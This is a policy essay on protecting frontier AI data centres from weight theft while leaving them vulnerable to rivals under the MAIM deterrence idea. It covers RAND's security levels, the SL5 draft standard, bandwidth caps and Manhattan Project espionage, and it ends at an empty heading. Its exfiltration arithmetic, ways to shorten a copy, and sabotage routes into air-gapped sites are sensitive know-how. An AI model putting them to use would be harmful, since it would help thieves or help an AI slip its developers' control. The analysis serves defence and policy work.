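# Securing AI labs against theft while leaving them open to rival strikes

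## Why keep AI sites closed to thieves but open to attack?

Companies train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, in a few very large data centres, and their researchers plan the work in laboratory offices. Here, "site" means either kind of place. Writers on national security now treat these sites as strategic assets. Some want them secured so that a foreign intelligence service cannot copy an expensive model. Others want them to stay within reach of a rival's sabotage or missiles, so that any state trying to dominate the others with AI would expect somebody to stop it.

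A government could in principle try to satisfy both camps by keeping spies out of AI sites without building bunkers, since locks do not stop missiles. Whether that works depends on what a thief wants to steal, what an attacker needs to reach, and how much the same measures would hinder both.

### What a thief gains, and what he still lacks

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce these weights by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, but anyone who copies the file has the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based much of his 2024 argument for tighter security on this fact in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that all the money and talent that go into a model count for nothing if a rival can take the finished file.

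A state that is behind can skip the most expensive part of the work by stealing a model. Thiergart (2025) described other attractions of theft in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. The thief can strip out the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, a rival copies a model that can do AI research by itself, just as the owner is about to set it to work on building better AI. The thief can then start the same process, and the owner's lead disappears.

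Besides weights, thieves may want a lab's research secrets, the methods that make training work or make it cheaper. Aschenbrenner guessed that an American lead in such methods could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. Thiergart thinks these secrets are harder to protect than weights, because one may amount to a couple of lines of code. She adds that a thief who knows how a lab works can sabotage it more intelligently.

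A stolen model file, however, does nothing until somebody runs it, which takes chips and a data centre to power and cool them. A terrorist group that wants a model's help with a weapon may need only a few chips, but a state that wants millions of copies doing research or running its economy needs a great many. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on both the number of chips a country has and the capability of its models. They also cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, so a thief who wants the next model needs his own training cluster. He also needs staff. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not do much for China without the recipe behind them.

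How much this reassures a defender depends on the thief. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) single out China because it has the engineers, the energy production and, "for now", the chips to compete seriously. Aschenbrenner thought China might even build more power supply than the United States. The stolen file could be the main thing such a rival lacked.

### Four kinds of protection

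People who call for "securing" AI sites may have any of four things in mind.

- **Theft protection** stops weights or research secrets from getting out. It includes isolated networks, staff vetting, guards and shielded rooms.
- **Hardening** helps a site survive a physical attack, through burial, blast-resistant construction or air defence.
- **Concealment** hides a site's existence, location, layout or purpose from rivals.
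- **Dispersal** spreads chips, staff or copies of the weights over several places, so that the loss of one does not end the project.

A site can be protected against theft but not attack, or the reverse. An ordinary warehouse with a well-isolated network and carefully vetted staff may be very hard to steal from, yet one missile could wreck it. A bunker with careless employees could survive the missile but be easy to steal from. Dispersing the model weights across sites to protect them from attack can even weaken protection against theft, since every additional copy has to be guarded.

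People in this dispute often confuse protection against theft with protection against attack, partly because the threats are listed together. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) names espionage, cyberattacks, sabotage and kinetic warfare together as dangers to data centres. Locks, bunkers and backup sites each address a different part of that list. The two kinds of protection are most easily confused in physical security. Aschenbrenner's requirements for a theft-proof data centre include "physical fortifications" because he expected a determined state to send special forces as well as hackers to steal from it. A wall that delays a raiding party protects against theft but does very little against a missile. In satellite images, though, a guarded compound in the early stages of construction may look much like a site being hardened against attack.

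### The case for locking the labs down

Aschenbrenner said American labs were then guarding their secrets about as well as an average start-up. Google DeepMind, whose security he thought might be the best in the industry, rated its own security 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He cited one security expert's estimate that even after a crash programme by private companies to improve security, China could probably steal the weights of a human-level system if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would reduce the odds below 10%.

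He drew on a report by RAND, an American research institute, to list what such a project would require. Data centres would have no network connection to the outside (an air gap), whether they trained models or ran them for users. Guards, access control and an on-site response force would match those of the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

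He accepted that all this would slow the work, but argued that a country working at 90 percent speed and keeping its results does better than one working at full speed and losing everything. He wanted to preserve the United States' lead because he thought one or two years would give it time to make superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race.

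Harris and Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, addressed the issue in April 2025 after a year of work and more than 100 interviews. They want the United States to be ready to build a new gigawatt-scale data centre with security designed in from the start. Upgrading existing sites may not be possible, and Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of them could become "stranded assets".

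The evidence behind their alarm is uneven. They write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and they cite unnamed lab insiders who said foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. But the public cases they cite concern other things, such as trade secrets from Google, an encryption key from Microsoft and private training data. This does not refute the claim, because a competent spy service would leave little for the public to find, but nobody outside can check it. The closeness of the race doesn't settle the matter either, since a small gap is compatible with a lot of theft or with rather little. In written testimony in 2026 to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood reported that observers generally put China's frontier AI about seven months behind America's. He blamed a state-backed campaign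 of theft for part of China's success, while granting that Chinese companies had sometimes competed legitimately.

Harris and Harris put more weight on sabotage than Aschenbrenner does. National security professionals described to them a scenario in which China watches an American lab approach superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's further work, and hands the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. A site that resists theft but not sabotage would solve only part of that problem, so they want a site that China can neither steal from nor sabotage. They also want the American project tied to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

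Thiergart makes a similar argument. She co-leads a task force that wants American labs to be able to adopt Security Level 5, RAND's term for security that can withstand the most capable states. She said this security would be worthwhile even if China has nearly caught up and has less to steal, because labs also need protection from sabotage. Once AI systems do most AI research, she argued, progress could accelerate so fast that a lab knocked out at the wrong moment never recovers.

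### The case for leaving them exposed

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that same vulnerability keeps the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He published the paper in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons that overwhelm everyone else, and perhaps defences that cancel out other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger anyway. Either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so it has strong reason to disable the project before it finishes. It can do so because frontier projects depend on huge, visible data centres and on staff and equipment that a capable state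 can reach. A government that understands this will expect to lose whatever it invests in a bid for dominance, so it has reason not to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They believe it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, and most of their advice is about keeping it stable. Critics dispute several steps of the argument, and Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks it into three claims and two conclusions to examine it.

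The threat is graduated. Hendrycks and colleagues offer an example of an escalation ladder, an ordered set of steps that one state may take against another's project:

| Step | Examples given by Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's communications, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
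| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; deleting code |
| Kinetic strikes | Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres at once; threats against targets unrelated to AI |

States use espionage to identify targets. Covert sabotage, by hackers or by insiders (people with authorised access), damages the project while leaving the victim unsure that anything happened. Overt cyberattacks sacrifice secrecy for a larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they urge states to improve their cyber options to avoid needing them. They want both sides to know these steps of escalation in advance, because a government that recognises an attack as limited has less reason to treat it as the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, and enough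 inspection to distinguish dangerous projects from sites that only serve ordinary customers.

The threat of attack can deter only if AI sites stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union rested on each side's ability to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A missile defence good enough to stop that retaliation would have made striking first thinkable, so the two governments agreed to limit such defences. A fortified AI data centre could weaken deterrence in a similar way, since a state that believed its project safe from attack might bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone can fortify a large data centre at a tolerable price, but they worry that rumours of an attempt would be enough to frighten a rival into acting.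 They recommend "formal understandings" that states will not pursue such fortifications, but do not define a fortification or say who would sign and how anyone would verify compliance.

The nuclear comparison is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes it as a teaching device and points out that nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, while MAIM works by pre-emption. A bunker is arguably more provocative than a missile shield, because it would protect the dangerous project itself, whereas a shield threatened the other side's ability to hit back.

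The treaty restricted missile defences but did not require either government to let spies read its warhead designs. In this respect, it is encouraging for anyone who wants AI sites protected from theft but open to attack, since an equivalent rule for AI could forbid bunkers without restricting security against theft. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, did not argue for the tightest possible security against theft.

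### Secure against terrorists, not against superpowers

They want labs secure enough to keep out well-resourced terrorist groups and stop insiders who might release a model on principle. Their suggestions for companies are mostly ordinary good practice, such as limiting access to weights to people who need it and running programmes to catch insider threats. Governments would help by sharing intelligence and changing the laws that limit background checks. They call security that could withstand the most capable states "implausible".

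Part of the reason is the burden of tighter security. Blocking every route a top-tier spy service might use could take years. Chinese citizens, they say, make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would have trouble passing government vetting. Dismissing all these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. Aschenbrenner considered much the same burden and thought it worth bearing.

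The deeper disagreement is over how much harm theft by a superpower would do. Aschenbrenner thinks it would destroy the lead that safety depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues find it "concerning" but think the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse, because nobody could undo it and terrorists would have the model too. They do not want any state to be the only one with capable AI. If two superpowers end up with similar models, Hendrycks and colleagues would rather the two compete over chip production and drones.

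They also claim that trying to keep superpowers out would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM. They don't explain how at that point, but at least two mechanisms are possible. Moving vetted researchers to a remote, sealed compound could make a rival think the project it fears has begun. Or the compound might succeed in keeping the rival out, leaving it with fewer covert options.

The ladder gives some support to the second reading. It places the theft of weights beside covert attacks on training runs, one step above ordinary spying. Copying a file doesn't disable the victim's model, but it gives the rival a model of its own, so theft can defeat a bid for dominance by ending the monopoly. On this view theft is one of the tools of deterrence. Perfect theft protection would remove that tool, and by keeping out hackers and recruited insiders it would probably hamper covert sabotage too, but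 it would not stop missiles. Securing sites against theft without hardening them against missiles could therefore preserve the part of the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues least want anyone to use.

Hendrycks and colleagues first posted the paper on 7 March 2025, and their revision of 14 April keeps the ABM comparison, the call for formal understandings, the escalation ladder that includes stolen weights, and the judgement on superpower-proof security. Hendrycks and Khoja's September restatement is milder about hardening. They advise states to avoid only hardening that a rival could see as "a drastic escalation", which seems to leave room for lesser measures, although they still want rival projects "visible and vulnerable". They do not repeat the standard of security against terrorists and insiders, and they count lax security at the labs among the facts that make sabotage feasible. They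 also give a reason to worry about tight security that the original passage on information security lacked. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

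## What do the strictest security levels for model weights require of a building?

Aschenbrenner pictured theft-proof data centres guarded like the most secure military bases. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that keeping out a superpower's spies would force researchers to move somewhere isolated. If either is right, a lab could hardly protect its weights from a top spy service without building something like a fortress.

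The two most detailed public accounts of the strictest security for model weights call for armed guards, windowless shielded rooms and a network with no outside connection, but not for bunkers, troops or air defences. Much of what they call for would fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

### RAND's five levels

The term Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which tried to give AI companies and governments a common security scale. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. The experts then estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class.

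Each of the five security levels should stop the matching class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. Most of the measures concern software, passwords and staff, but the requirements for the building also grow with each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND wants of the place that holds the weights |
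|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A standard cloud provider's data centre, with its usual guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times, and regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | At least a separate room for the lab's machines, with people and electronic systems guarding every way in |
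| SL5 | The handful of operations to which a top state gives priority | Armed guards at all times, nobody alone with the machines, and protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or stop it from running. A site could therefore meet RAND's SL5 and still be easy to disable.

The experts agreed closely about the first two levels and much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. RAND's list for SL5 is therefore a compromise among people who disagreed about whether the goal was achievable. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

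### Armed guards, but no garrison

The building starts to matter at SL4, where a lab must keep its weights in what RAND calls a protected setup, physically separate from everything else. The setup can range from a single machine to a whole data centre. Its machines may not share a room with untrusted equipment, stand in view of a window or be separated from strangers by only a thin wall. Neither one person nor two people together should be able to reach them without someone else's approval, and nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick near them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions.

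At SL5, several armed guards are on duty at all times. Even authorised staff may not work with the system alone. Inspectors check every device often, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden bugs and swapped cables. The protection must match US government requirements for its most tightly held secrets, though the government need not certify it.

Some of these requirements come from the military. From SL4 upwards, people with direct access to the weights go through a reliability programme comparable to the one the US Defense Department runs for people who work with nuclear weapons. The SL5 benchmark specifies "multiple armed guards", but RAND does not ask for soldiers. Aschenbrenner, who drew on the report, went well beyond it on this point. RAND does expect labs to need help from the national security agencies, in the form of advice, counterintelligence support and lists of trusted suppliers.

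RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-in, in which trained agents drug or overpower the guards. Ordinary criminals did something similar in 2007, when robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. For a state, this method is riskier than a quiet entry because, if the agents are caught, their training makes it easier to work out who sent them.

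The list also includes military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND thinks seizing a data centre would be "not too difficult" for a state, whose forces train for much harder targets, but that it would carry an enormous cost and probably provoke serious retaliation.

None of the SL5 measures would hold off an army. RAND defines SL5 as a level that could plausibly stop "most" top-priority operations, and an invasion can be one of the exceptions. The American armed forces presumably protect American data centres from foreign troops.

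A lab that fears only theft has to keep attackers from reading the weights, even if they take the building. RAND calls for the weights to be encrypted, with no backup way to recover a lost key. A later standard suggests that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If that worked, raiders might occupy the whole site and still not get a model.

### A room for secrets

The later standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top level into draft requirements. They published version 0.1, which they label preliminary, in March 2026. They thank contributors including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, but note that contributors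 do not necessarily endorse the whole standard.

The strictest security levels assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The typical defender is a lab close to automating its own research, when its model may be worth more for internal use than for the revenue it brings in from customers.

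The lab's protected network is air-gapped, but encrypted links may connect several sites, including research offices in a city such as San Francisco. At each end of a link, the lab installs encryption devices from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The network contains weight enclaves, which are even more isolated and are the only places where anyone may use the protected weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Enclaves may not connect directly to one another, and staff must carry any large transfer between them on encrypted disks.

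This arrangement partly addresses the worry that tight security would force researchers to move somewhere remote, since they could stay in the city if they worked in secure rooms there. However, Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can protect a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also concede that their rules may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. A lab that followed these rules would have a reason to concentrate its chips in one place, which would make them an easier target.

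All equipment on the protected network, and every desk with access to it, must be inside a "Red Zone". These rooms are modeled on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive for places where staff handle especially restricted material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one unbroken barrier, with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio waves and the view. Pipes, ducts and power lines must pass through the barrier without leaving a gap.

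The room must also keep electronic signals from leaking out. Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with the work they do. Someone nearby can sometimes learn secrets by measuring either. RAND notes that many people think stealing a whole frontier model this way is infeasible, because the weights are so large and the leak so slow. But an encryption key is far smaller and may be all a thief needs. Red Zones therefore have radio shielding and their own power conditioning, and nobody may use wireless devices in them.

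Inside a weight enclave, the racks that process protected models need another layer of shielding. The draft figure is 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the full 100 decibels is necessary.

People enter through a small vestibule with interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind an authorised person. Only staff with the highest of the lab's five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone must respond to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes if secret material lies in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which limit applies to a hall full of running servers. The shorter one seems more suitable, and in practice it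 would require guards on site or very close by.

The strictest levels in the draft do not require burial, blast-resistant walls, air defence or soldiers. The draft describes Red Zones as "physically hardened environments", which could easily mislead someone who takes hardening to mean protection against bombs. The requirements that follow concern sound, radio signals, doors and unauthorised people. The draft includes perimeter fences as one possible outer layer, to help detect an intruder before he reaches the secure room.

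Version 0.1 is incomplete and states that SL5 will need many further controls. Its new requirements do not include RAND's armed guards, for instance. The absence of bunkers is still some evidence that SL5 will not require them, because Version 0.1 was designed to start with whatever takes longest to arrange, such as the construction of facilities. A lab that had to put its data centre underground would need to know that first.

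Thiergart and colleagues also say that which parts of ICD 705 are relevant depends on the threat. A lab may worry only about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research methods and AI systems that act against their developers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore accept that protection against theft alone can require fewer measures, but they do not list which construction rules apply in each case, so nobody could yet write a theft-only building code from their text.

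It is also an open question whether a weight enclave needs only its own rack, its own room, or a separate building, and how isolated separate Red Zones must be from one another in their power, cooling and fire suppression. An area with no network path to protected information may be in the same building as a Red Zone, so a lab could presumably put its secure rooms inside a larger commercial site.

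### Why a slow cable protects a large file

A sealed room would be of little use if a thief could send the weights out through its network connection. The lab cannot cut that connection, because researchers and AI agents elsewhere on the protected network need the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware at the edge of the enclave to limit how much data can leave per second, so that the connection is too slow for stealing the weights. The limit holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief.

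The idea works because a frontier model is enormous and written answers are small. The time needed to copy a model out is

time = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (bits per second)

where the parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, or eight bits. The file is 8 trillion bits long. Through a connection limited to 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, a thief who had the line to himself would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. At 100 kilobits per second he would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

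These speeds are illustrations, since the draft leaves the actual limit open. For SL4, RAND suggested that the network connections of a protected setup should together carry no more than a small share of the weights per year, for example 5 percent. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years, whatever the size of the model. For SL5, RAND suggested that no more than 50 gigabytes should leave the isolated network each month by any route, including disks and paper.

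For the trillion-parameter model, which fills 1,000 gigabytes, SL5's monthly allowance adds up to a full copy in 20 months. The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12,000 gigabytes. But a lab at SL5 must also follow the SL4 rules, so the SL4 network limit would still apply, and several people have to approve anything that leaves.

A cap on outgoing data can hinder the lab's own work. A limit of 100 kilobits per second lets through roughly 2,000 words of plain English text per second, which is ample for a team of people reading answers. But if each running copy of a model writes 50 words per second, the unedited output of 40 copies would reach the limit, and a lab that automates its research may want thousands of copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only what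 others need. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this kind of limit. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

A thief can halve the wait by accepting a rougher copy, with half a byte for each parameter, or by breaking into two enclaves that hold the same model and taking a different half from each. A lab would need to allow for such cases when setting its limit. The method also depends on models staying much larger than the outputs people need from them. It doesn't protect research secrets, which are small enough to pass through any usable connection in an instant.

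A thief who cannot copy model weights over a slow network connection has reason to carry them out of the building instead, since a thousand gigabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. At SL5, RAND would therefore let staff take data out only on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For a thousand-gigabyte model, the limit is 10 gigabytes per device, so a thief would have to smuggle out a hundred devices.

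Physical access also matters because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect data from someone who can attack the hardware directly. Until they do, the room has to keep attackers away from the chips.

RAND describes another approach that would move some of this burden back to the machine. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. A larger version could hold a model's weights and use them to answer questions, but have no circuit that could read them out. RAND thought this would be far more robust than its other measures, but knew of no such device. The device would probably still need armed guards, since RAND's other SL5 rules also apply to it.

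### A secure site for finished models

Training is hard to protect because researchers constantly change the software and want to look inside the model. A finished model that only answers questions is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for sites that only do inference, which means running a trained model. RAND intends these to be SL5 facilities, able to protect a model from the most advanced states.

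The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Some connections pass through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep the critical components as simple as possible and prove mathematically that they behave as specified. In return for this security, the operators accept fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access.

RAND says that these sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Its 2024 report called SL5 unachievable at that time, but that judgement covered training, research and public services, while the new design covers a narrow use under conditions that most customers would not tolerate. RAND recommends the new design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It advises starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the claim has not yet been tested at a working site.

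### How far governments and labs have got

The SL5 draft borrows heavily from the American government's existing rules for secure rooms, shielded enclosures and protected cables. The government wrote those rules for classified information, but a frontier data centre is much larger and busier than a typical secure office. Thiergart and colleagues think ICD 705 may need an update, with additions specific to AI data centres.

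In 2026, outside groups were still asking for basic federal rules for the industry as a whole. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the sites that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place and attract both capable states and sophisticated insiders. In June, the American Security Project urged the federal government to set minimum standards for the cyber and physical security of AI data centres, and to designate them as the seventeenth sector of critical infrastructure, under the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Designation alone would not keep out a top spy service. RAND noted in 2024 that, according to American intelligence, several foreign agencies could already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure.

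The labs' current security level is uncertain. According to a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". But labs may be breaking some rules even at these levels. SL2 requires a lab to keep its weights exclusively on servers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected labs to phase this out. A lab where that happened would have failed SL2, however good its other defences were.

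The evidence is consistent with labs having many of the measures from the first two levels and perhaps some from the third, but it gives no reason to think that any lab is near SL5. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges that the data centres now under construction are "not on track" to be secure against advanced state attackers. Companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and many of them will house frontier models for years.

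The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to design new chips or build shielded halls, though it may be enough to change passwords, permissions and working habits. A lab that wants this option therefore has to start work on the building years before it knows whether it will need SL5.

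## Do fences and isolation stop state spies?

During the Second World War, the United States designed its atomic bomb at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico with fences, guards, censors and strict rules about who could know what. At least four people who worked there spied for the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy of the American bomb in 1949.

Fences do little against a state that can recruit someone inside them. But the Los Alamos spies stole ideas, which they could carry out in a notebook or in memory. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, so isolation may protect them much better than it protected the bomb's design.

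### Life behind the fence

The leaders of the American atomic bomb programme handed it to the army in 1942 partly because they thought the army could best keep it secret. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they feared that if Germany found out, it would speed up its own bomb programme, or spy on or sabotage the American one.

Los Alamos was meant to be the most secure site of all, and newcomers had trouble even finding it. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the physicist Nicholas Metropolis followed cryptic instructions to an unmarked office in Santa Fe, where he was sent to a second address. The wire fence around the technical area was 9½ feet high and had barbed wire on top, an automatic alarm and 159 floodlights. A second fence enclosed the whole community, and military police guarded the gates of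 both.

From December 1943, army censors read all private mail at Los Alamos. McClenahan notes in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos* that they checked both incoming and outgoing letters. Security staff also reviewed telegrams and listened to some long-distance calls. Until autumn 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. After that they could take trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and army intelligence agents watched the surrounding towns.

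General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, also wanted to divide the work inside the fence so that each person learned only what his job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought the scientists had to talk freely to solve their problems. He started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work, and Groves complained that it revealed too much of the overall project. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. According to the Nuclear Museum, top scientists wore white badges that admitted them to Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress.

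People at Los Alamos were careless about the rules. Night patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week. WSMR Museum's *Life at Los Alamos* (2020) recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman found a hole in the fence and amused himself by repeatedly leaving through the gate and coming back through the hole until the guards noticed. Whenever somebody repaired the hole, another appeared.

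### How the secrets got out

The spies did not need a hole in the fence. Each had a pass and a job to do inside.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis, came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. He had been passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union since about the end of 1941. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which sets off a bomb by squeezing its plutonium core with explosives. Carr and McGehee (2021) write in *The fourth atomic spy* that nobody knew the implosion bomb better than he did, since he had done a great deal to develop it. According to *Spies*, an archived web history of Los Alamos, he gave sketches of the bomb to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence. They met in June 1945 in Santa Fe, which the travel rules were supposed to keep off limits.

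Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, when he was 19. He supplied data on implosion and other parts of the design. His friend Saville Sax carried some of the material, and Spyscape's *The Boy Who Betrayed America* names Lona Cohen as Hall's later contact. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Hall's secrets reached the Soviet Union before Fuchs's.

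David Greenglass, an army machinist, worked on parts for the implosion bomb. His wife Ruth took what he learned to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence. Pruitt, a writer for History.com, says that in mid-1945 Greenglass supplied notes and a hand-drawn sketch of the bomb.

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* notes that most people who spied on the project volunteered, for ideological reasons rather than money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, but none of them knew the other two were spies, so Moscow could check one man's account against another's. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed what Fuchs had reported.

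The same history estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by "at least 12-18 months", and refers readers to books by David Holloway and by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin for such estimates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so without the spies the test would have come between August 1950 and February 1951 at the earliest. This estimate can't be checked. The Soviet device was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build it because spies could deliver a design, but not the uranium or the reactors to make plutonium.

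### What the barriers prevented

Germany and Japan never penetrated the Manhattan Project. German physicists suspected that the British or Americans were working on a bomb, but they had only rumours to go on. The Soviet Union faced the same fences and did penetrate the project, because it could recruit people whom Germany and Japan could not. The American authorities quickly caught most German spies, while hundreds of Americans supplied secret information to the Soviet Union, which had even better sources in Britain.

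Watching suspects sometimes worked where physical barriers could not. In February 1943, Manhattan Project security officers learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists at Berkeley. They watched the scientists and, where they could, had them drafted into the military and assigned to less sensitive work. In early 1944, the project dismissed several employees of its Chicago laboratory suspected of passing on secrets.

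Compartments also limited some of the damage. The fourth known Los Alamos spy, an army technician named Oscar Seborer, probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit and something about its measuring equipment. Carr and McGehee think he had only a limited view of the rest. Compartments could not limit Fuchs's knowledge in the same way, because he needed to understand the design to work on it.

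Stricter vetting might have kept out some of the spies, but it would have kept out other scientists too. The project was short of qualified people, so it weighed the risk of each doubtful employee against what he could contribute. Groves later said that finishing quickly came first. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, despite his past links with communists and a warning from an army counterintelligence officer that those links might continue. An AI lab that wants to exclude every researcher with worrying foreign ties would also have to weigh the risk they pose against what they could contribute.

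The fences also could not hide the project's existence. Soviet intelligence heard of British and American talk of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the army set up its organisation to build one. The source was probably John Cairncross, a British civil servant. British and American scientists had also begun withholding papers on fission to keep the subject secret. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin about the danger.

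### Isolation at Natanz

Los Alamos was remote and fenced. Decades later, Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had guards, underground halls and control computers with no connection to the internet. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges there. By outside estimates, Iran had to replace around a thousand of them. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

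The attackers relied on people and companies with ordinary reasons to bring equipment or software into the plant, so they did not have to defeat the guards or find a hidden network connection. Any large site has such people because its machines need parts, updates and repairs. A data centre with many thousands of chips needs many such people.

However, Stuxnet is stronger evidence about sabotage than about theft. A saboteur has to get a small program into an isolated network and can then leave it to run, while someone stealing weights also has to get a very large file out.

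### The engineer with a badge

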